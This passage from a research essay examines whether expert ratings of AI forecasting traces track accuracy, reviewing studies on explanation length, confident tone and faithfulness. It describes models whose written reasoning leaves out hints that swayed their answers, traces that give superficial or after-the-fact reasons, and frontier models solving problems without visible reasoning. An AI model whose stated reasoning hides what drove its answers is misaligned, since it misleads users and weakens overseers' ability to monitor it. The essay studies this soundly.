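Models show a similar gap between describing causes and forecasting outcomes. In *WorldReasoner*, agents that could search for news got 68.8% of their forecasts right, compared with 64.4% when they also had to draw a graph of the events that would cause the outcome. The difference may be due to chance, since the six models answered questions from the same set of 120, but drawing the graphs clearly didn't make the forecasts much more accurate.

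In the graph condition, agents identified more of the events that later proved important, and cited more relevant sources, when their forecasts were correct. Part of this link between reasoning and accuracy comes from the way the benchmark measures reasoning. Its key events are chosen in hindsight, by how much they affected the outcome, and an agent that expected the right outcome would naturally mention more of the events that led to it. This problem doesn't arise when experts rate traces before the outcome is known.

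Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found a wider gap. They turned published scientific advances into questions about what would happen, how and when. GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, picked the right mechanism from four options 79.2% of the time. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49.1% of the time, while always answering "No" would have been right 57% of the time.

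Many of the yes-or-no questions concern one narrow finding, such as how a type of drug affects pain relief in mice, and some slightly alter the real result. Telling the altered results from the real ones is an odd test of forecasting. But the study also had models propose their own solutions, which an automated judge scored from 0 to 10. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, the score for specificity rose from 2.9 to 6.2, while the score for similarity to the solution scientists found rose only from 2.2 to 3.3. A panel that scores depth would probably notice the greater specificity and could easily mistake it for greater accuracy.

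Comparing whole models gives more promising evidence of a link between highly rated reasoning and accuracy. Yang and colleagues link GPT-5's high scores for combining evidence to its better predictions on Prophet Arena. But with 11 models and settings, a correlation has to exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant, and newer models tend to both write and forecast better for many reasons.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reasoning

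*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) provides an unusually clear case because two of its models were equally accurate but gave very different reasons. The models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on a benchmark, the same task Wen and colleagues gave their specialists. As in that study, a model had to choose correctly regardless of which idea was presented first.

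The researchers first trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 170 pairs with explanations taken from published papers. They then used two versions of reinforcement learning, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which differ in how they turn rewards into changes to the model. In both, the model gained 3 points for a right answer, lost 3 for a wrong one, and could gain or lose another point for format, but the quality of its reasoning did not affect the score.

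Both models got 620 of the 869 test pairs right (71.35%). The DAPO model kept writing coherent reasoning, but the Dr. GRPO model's traces became shorter during training until they often contained superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates.

Other versions made the picture stranger. One, which skipped the initial training on explanations, ended up repeating three or four sentences before each answer. Another gave no reasoning at all. The researchers also tested the models on 1,750 pairs from Wen and colleagues:

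| What the model wrote | Main test | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 77.1% | 63.4% |
| The same few sentences | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Superficial reasons | 71.35% | 67.5% |
| Coherent reasoning, first trained on papers' explanations | 71.35% | 61.8% |
| Coherent reasoning, first trained on GPT-5's explanations | 68.9% | 56.5% |

On the second test, the two models with coherent reasoning came last. The two models that had tied on the first test differed by nearly six points, which is more than three standard errors if the pairs are independent. This doesn't show that coherent reasoning makes forecasts worse, because each row is a single training run and the first coherent model beat the one without reasoning, 48.4% to 45.7%, on a third test with ideas from outside language processing.

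No panel rated these traces; the researchers read them and described what they saw. Experts would predictably have given the coherent model high ratings and the superficial one low ratings, although the two tied. A reader who took those ratings as a guide to accuracy would have credited the coherent model with an advantage it didn't have. The low ratings would have been fair to the superficial model's text, but a bad reason to ignore its forecasts, which were the best of the five on the second test. The model had learned something in training about which ideas succeed that its explanations didn't convey.

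"More recent" may be a sensible reason. Mule and colleagues point out that newer ideas are often stronger, and the model may have recognised newer methods from their descriptions. An expert would still be right to mark the trace down, because the prompt contains no dates that would let a reader check the claim.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

The closest test of blind expert ratings against later results also comes from research on AI. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) took research ideas that expert reviewers had scored from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them. They had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. Of these ideas, 19 came from people and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. A new group of 58 reviewers scored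 the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| | Score before | Score after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
| Excitement, AI ideas | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |

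Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective than the human ones by more than a point. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored lower, although with 43 projects this difference could be chance. The scores of the AI's ideas clearly fell much more than those of the human ideas. Anyone who had chosen the AI's ideas for their higher first scores would not have gotten the advantage they expected.

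The correlations measure whether, among ideas from the same source, the better-rated ones turned out better. They are all weak, but the samples are small. For the effectiveness of the AI's ideas, the 95% interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so a useful relationship is still possible. Each project also had only four or five reviews afterwards, and noise in those scores pulls the correlations towards zero.

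The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Many of the first reviewers scored ideas on the assumption that they would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Experts who rate forecasts can make the same mistake if they reward a convincing mechanism without asking how often it operates. Reviewers also missed practical flaws that became obvious later, such as weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements. One of the AI's ideas relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, much like the invented base rate in Trace A.

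This differs from forecasting in two important ways. The reviewers rated ideas, not explanations of why an idea would succeed. The later result was also a set of reviewers' scores, although those reviewers could see real experimental results. A forecast's outcome doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and nobody has to spend a hundred hours producing it.

### Linking ratings to Brier scores

A study of expert ratings and model forecasts could therefore be cheaper and more decisive than any of these. The experts would rate the traces before the questions resolve, so that outcome bias can't affect the scores, and would see the probability only after scoring everything else. Once the questions resolve, the researchers would compare the ratings with Brier scores.

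The comparison goes badly wrong if it ignores how hard the questions are. Suppose two models answer an easy question and a hard one:

| | Rating | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, model 1 | 4.6 | 0.04 |
| Easy question, model 2 | 4.4 | 0.02 |
| Hard question, model 1 | 3.4 | 0.26 |
| Hard question, model 2 | 3.2 | 0.24 |

On each question, the trace with the higher rating has the worse forecast. Across all four traces, higher ratings go with lower (better) Brier scores, with a correlation of −0.97, but only because easy questions produce both clear explanations and good scores.

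The simplest remedy is to subtract the average rating and the average Brier score for each question before comparing them. Karvetski and colleagues' advantage over the crowd does a similar job on the accuracy side. A regression can also separate the models:

Brier score = question effect + model effect + b × rating + error

The question effect accounts for each question's difficulty, and the model effect for each model's average skill. If b is negative, a model's better-rated traces tend to accompany its more accurate forecasts. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular forecast from a model they already use needs to know whether this is so. Choosing between models depends instead on whether models with higher average ratings are more accurate, and testing that requires many models as well as many questions.

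The regression should also include word count. If b then falls to zero, the panel has mostly measured length. The researchers should run the analysis separately for each criterion, since factual accuracy may predict Brier scores when clarity doesn't. If they combine the criteria using weights chosen to predict forecast accuracy, they have to test those weights on new questions.

Such a study needs to be large. If one expert's rating has a reliability of 0.30, the average of three experts' ratings has a reliability of 0.56. If a perfectly reliable rating would have a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy, the observed correlation would then be about 0.19 × √0.56 ≈ 0.14. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 390 independent traces. With three models per question, subtracting the question averages removes a third of the information, so the study needs about 580 traces on nearly 200 questions.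 With the earlier schedule of 180 traces on 60 questions, it could reliably detect only an observed correlation of about 0.25 or higher.

If more questions are available, having just one expert rate each trace takes fewer ratings overall. The observed correlation would fall to 0.10, so the study would need about 1,080 traces on 360 questions, but that means 1,080 ratings instead of the 1,740 needed with three experts per trace. The same expert should rate all three models on a question, so that subtracting the question average also removes that expert's strictness. The study would then be limited by the supply of questions, since Metaculus's spring tournament had only 99 on which it could compare bots with professionals.

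These figures are calculated as if traces on different questions were independent. All the models' forecasts tend to be wrong together on questions about the same election or central bank, so the researchers should resample whole groups of related questions when they calculate the uncertainty.

Researchers also have to match each trace to the forecast from the same run, not to an average of several runs, and they should plot accuracy across the whole range of ratings instead of reporting only a correlation. If model traces follow the same pattern as people's rationales, accuracy will mostly differ at the low end of the scale. A panel could then use a low score as a reason to check a forecast without treating a forecast rated 4.8 as better than one rated 4.3.

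## What experiments show about convincing explanations

In the forecasting tournament, longer rationales got higher ratings, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Length itself may have impressed the raters, or the longer rationales may have contained more facts. To find out, researchers have to change one feature of a text and see whether the ratings change. Most experiments of this kind used lay readers and texts other than forecasts, so applying the results to an expert panel requires some extrapolation.

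### Length and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 179 people estimate how likely it was that a language model had answered an exam or trivia question correctly. The model's reply began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long replies, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 words for the short ones.

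Readers trusted confident replies more than hesitant ones, and long replies more than short ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one in 54% of comparisons when they saw long explanations, and in 57% when they saw no explanation. Guessing would give 50%.

In a separate experiment with the models' ordinary explanations, readers scored about 60%. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored 75% to 78%, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates improved. Confident wording therefore helps readers when it tracks reliability and otherwise misleads them.

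Changing the tone also changed some of the arguments. In one published example, two carts collide and stick together, and the question is what they then have in common; the right answer is velocity. The hesitant version includes the objection that the carts may not move in the same direction, but carts that are stuck together must do so. Some readers may have reacted to poor arguments as well as to the hesitant tone.

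Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They told language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the texts themselves. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative texts. They also found more errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although by the researchers' count the cautious texts had fewer factual errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

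The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their count isn't a neutral standard. Still, the result makes sense, because checking a claim takes more work than judging its tone. The crowdworkers also showed signs of a halo effect. When a text answered the wrong request, they marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction as well as for irrelevance.

Ratings like these can also change how models write. Assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with the crowdworkers' scores for overall quality. Llama 2, a model trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and a comparison of a few models can't isolate the effect of training. But a developer who rewards a forecasting model for high panel ratings has reason to check whether its language becomes more confident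 while its Brier scores stay the same.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* summarises research in which people also preferred explanations that had more causal factors, or that added a label for the thing being explained, even though the label explained nothing. A preference for more causes can mislead readers of forecasts. A story with three steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, has only a 51% chance overall, but a reader may find it more convincing than a one-step story with an 80% chance.

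### Whether experts resist better

In the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. One of these findings was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking someone else's point of view, while the bad one only restated the finding. Some versions of both added that brain scans pointed to circuits in the frontal lobe, a detail that explained nothing.

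Adding irrelevant neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying with the neuroscience than without it.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a similar study online with 430 people at six levels of expertise. They used an ordinal model, so its effects are in log-odds, not points on the rating scale. A good explanation raised ratings by 0.70 compared with a bad one. Their published coefficients imply the following effects for the irrelevant neuroscience:

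| Expertise | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|
| No high school diploma | +1.01 |
| High school diploma | +0.70 |
| General university degree | +0.39 |
| Degree in natural sciences | +0.09 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | −0.22 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | −0.53 |

People with a high school diploma found a meaningless sentence about the brain as convincing as a real explanation. The differences between education levels are equal because the model assumes a linear trend, but the direction agrees with the 2008 result. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments also found a mild effect among lay readers.

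Väth and colleagues did not find that experts were significantly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones. Some experts rated the empty explanations 2 or 3 on a scale from −3 to 3. With only 84 people in the top two groups, the study could have missed a moderate advantage. An earlier study they cite did find a large gap between experts' average ratings of good explanations (1.53) and bad ones (−0.66).

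An economist on a panel would probably not be persuaded by an irrelevant remark about the yield curve, but might still accept that Marland's central bank will cut its rate "because conditions now favour easing", which restates the forecast as if it were a reason. Anchors for depth that require a mechanism would help, because they prompt the rater to look for one.

Experts who aren't swayed by jargon may still be swayed by length. The raters in the forecasting tournament had forecast the same questions themselves, and they still favoured long rationales. A panel can test its own experts for this by having an editor lengthen some traces without adding facts, then showing the original and longer versions to different raters. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference requires about 175 ratings of the original versions and 175 of the longer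 ones. That is a lot for one panel, but several panels could pool their results.

### Whether the explanations people like help them decide

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), 65 participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right three times out of four, recommended an answer and explained it either by listing the main ingredients it had recognised or by showing four similar meals. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation.

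Most participants preferred the ingredient lists (63%) and trusted them more (65%). The two kinds of explanation worked about equally well when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which is easy to see when photographs of fries appear next to the churros.

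Explanations of either kind improved decisions overall. Participants got 74% right with them and 68% with the recommendation alone, but accepting every recommendation would have got them 75%. The preference for ingredient lists was only just statistically significant, though Buçinca and colleagues got the same main results when they repeated the experiment with an almost identical design.

The preference also depended on the task. Another 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the similar meals. So did 8 of 11 people who made their own decisions while thinking aloud. The researchers suspect that both groups studied the explanations more carefully than people normally do when making a decision. Experts on a panel also have to study every trace, so their favourites may differ from those of a bond trader who has two minutes to decide whether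 to rely on a forecast.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict what a model would do. The 32 participants, all students, worked with one model that classified film reviews and another that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. In one test, they saw an explanation of a prediction and then guessed what the model would predict after a change to the input.

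The students' ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them in that test. An explanation that combined four methods was among the best rated, yet it brought no clear improvement. However, most of the estimated improvements were uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the test could have missed a modest link between ratings and usefulness. The explanations were also mostly lists of influential words or numbers, not written arguments.

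For a forecasting trace, the natural measure of usefulness is whether it improves the reader's own forecast. If an event has probability p and the reader forecasts f, then:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose the right probability of a rate cut in Marland is 20%, and a reader starts at 30%, for an expected Brier score of 0.17. Trace A, which uses an invented base rate, moves them to 55%, and the score worsens to 0.28. Trace B moves them only to 23%, and the score improves to 0.16. The reader would be correct to rate Trace A as more persuasive, even though it made their forecast worse. Researchers can measure this effect by having readers forecast before and after they see a trace, then comparing the two forecasts once the question resolves.

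Knowing when to distrust a model is only part of making a good decision. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording to the model's confidence helped readers recognise doubtful answers but did not improve their own answers to the exam questions. Most of them lacked the knowledge to find better ones. An economist who distrusts a forecast of 72% is better placed, because they can look up the bank's record.

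### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation may improve users' decisions without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) illustrate this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* with a hypothetical system that highlights the words supposedly responsible for its answer. The system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations, and their decisions improve, even though none of the highlighted text influenced the answer.

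They conclude that human ratings measure plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning unless they already know how the model reasons, in which case they don't need the explanation. They add that comparing explanations with correct answers doesn't help either, because that tests what the model should have done.

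This claim is slightly too strong for forecasts. If the reasoning in a trace supports 30% and the model then forecasts 72%, an expert can tell that the written argument doesn't account for the number. But when the reasoning does support the forecast, the expert can't tell whether the trace is faithful or the model reached the number before writing the argument.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies what happens inside a model, so a critic can always find a case where the two differ. They want measures of how faithful explanations are for a given task or kind of input. For example, a forecasting model's traces might show fairly accurately how it forecasts interest rates but not how it forecasts elections.

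Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, provide an example of how far readers' preferences can be from what a model actually wrote. They used questions about which facts were true at the same time, and compared four kinds of text. One was the original reasoning trace from DeepSeek R1. Another model wrote a summary of that trace and an explanation of the answer, both after the fact. The fourth text came from a program that picked out the relevant facts. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind from 1 to 5:

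| | R1's trace | Summary | Later explanation | Program's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each step is easy to follow | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| No major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Agrees with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

R1's trace is the only one of these texts that a model wrote while working toward its answer, and readers liked it least. The researchers count "no major gaps" and "agrees with the facts given" as measures of faithfulness, but these are closer to measures of coherence and accuracy. A panel that replaces raw traces with tidy summaries can therefore expect higher ratings, but its experts will see less of what the model wrote before it answered.

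The researchers also trained four small models on each kind of text. Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for three of the four, while the program's correct, readable text was among the least useful. A text can evidently help a model learn without pleasing human readers. As *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) points out, this kind of training rarely requires the traces to be correct or easy to read. Accurate predictions can also come with superficial reasons, as they did from the model that predicted research results.

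These ratings complicate the finding that readers prefer long explanations. R1's traces are wordy, while the summaries were limited to 100 words. Perhaps readers prefer a paragraph to a single sentence but dislike pages of rambling text. This is a guess, because the study didn't vary length alone, but a panel shouldn't assume that readers who prefer the longer of two short rationales will also prefer the longer of two traces that run to a thousand words or more.

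### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers can test whether a trace is faithful without asking anyone whether it is convincing. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

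Both models are old, but the method is easy to apply to forecasts. Suppose a model gives a rate cut in Marland a 45% chance. When the prompt also includes a betting market's price of 70%, the forecast rises to 66%, yet the trace still mentions only inflation and mortgage lending. An expert who sees only the second trace can't tell that the market price raised the forecast. Researchers would need to run each version of the prompt several times, because a model's forecasts vary even with the same prompt.

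*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this use of hints, arguing that a trace can be faithful without mentioning them. The objection has some force. Every explanation leaves things out, and inflation may also have influenced the forecast, in which case the trace is incomplete but not false.

The omission can still mislead someone who uses the forecast. A trader who believes the model reached 66% independently might take it as confirmation of the market's 70%, and so count the market price twice. This risk is much the same whether researchers call the trace unfaithful or just incomplete.

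The rationale given with a forecast may leave out some of the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the text that open-weight reasoning models write while thinking differs from the answer they then give. If a panel rates only the final rationale, the organisers should keep the longer trace so that they can check whether the rationale omits a source that influenced the forecast.

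### Swapping traces and altering statements

*TimeOmni-o1* compares true pairs with random ones and also runs a test that alters the text. In this system, a language model reads a series of past values and a description of an event, such as a weather report. It writes a trace that ends in an instruction, for example that solar output will stay well below its usual peak. A separate forecasting model then uses the language model's internal representation of the text to produce the numbers.

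The judge, GPT-5.4, received a plot of each forecast and its exact numbers, but not the actual outcome. Forecasts scored 3.26 on average with their own traces and 2.53 with other samples' traces. A 3 means the general direction is right but some detail is clearly wrong, so the average match was mediocre. On questions with text answers, the same kind of comparison gave averages of 4.72 and 1.45. The gap is probably smaller for forecasts because many of them look alike. A trace that describes a midday peak, for example, will fit most days of solar output. The researchers didn't check the judge's scores against human ratings.

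A panel could make the swap stricter by exchanging only the probabilities that two models gave for the same question. If experts say that Trace A supports 20% as well as it supports 72%, their ratings depend little on the probability.

The researchers tested whether the traces only justified finished forecasts by changing the text and checking whether the forecast changed accordingly. For each sample, they replaced the sentence about the size of the peak with five alternatives, which ranged from a small fraction of the usual high to well above it. They kept everything else the same, ran the forecasting model on each version and recorded the highest value it predicted for the period affected by the event.

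The forecasting model clearly used the statement. The order of the five peaks had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the order of the five statements, where chance would give zero. In 97.0% of samples, the highest statement produced a higher peak than the lowest, compared with 50% by chance.

This is good evidence about one link in the process, but the edited sentences came from Claude Sonnet 4.6's training traces, not from traces the system wrote itself. The result also doesn't show why the language model chooses one statement over another. It might write "well below the usual peak" because it has seen a similar series before, and then add a sentence about rain.

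For questions with text answers, the researchers used a weaker argument. The judge found that traces supported right answers better than wrong ones (4.90 against 4.43), and the researchers argue that after-the-fact justifications would support both equally. But wrong answers are usually harder to justify, even when the reasons come after the decision. Altering the trace is more informative because it doesn't depend on how good the justification looks.

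Researchers could apply this test to the probability in the Marland example by changing Trace B's "6 of 24" to "18 of 24" and its 25% to 75%, deleting the final forecast, and having the model continue. If it still answers 20%, the base rate in the text had little influence. If it answers 70%, the text can influence the forecast, though other factors may still have produced the original 20%. The model might also recheck its sources and correct the false figure, so researchers should read what it writes next before they count an unchanged forecast as a sign of unfaithfulness.

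Results like these may not carry over from one generation of models to the next. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### A useful argument that isn't a record

A trace can be worth reading even if it isn't a record of what the model did. A judge assesses a lawyer's brief by its evidence and logic, not by whether the same arguments first convinced the lawyer. An economist can look up whether Marland's bank cut its rate at 6 of 24 such meetings. If it did, the base rate is a good reason to expect no cut, whether or not the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg treat plausibility and faithfulness as useful for different purposes, and their invented system with the random words helps its users.

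On this view, an expert panel rates the argument, which experts are well placed to judge. This works best when readers use the argument to form their own forecast. For example, a reasoning trace might contain a sound argument for 20%, while the model forecasts 35% because of a market price. A reader can accept the argument, settle on about 20%, and treat the 35% as a separate opinion whose source they don't know. They shouldn't trust the 35% more because the argument was good.

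The reply doesn't help a developer who wants to fix the model. If the traces repeatedly contain poor base rates, the obvious repair is to supply better ones. But if the forecasts actually come from market prices, better base rates will improve the traces, and perhaps their ratings, without changing the forecasts.
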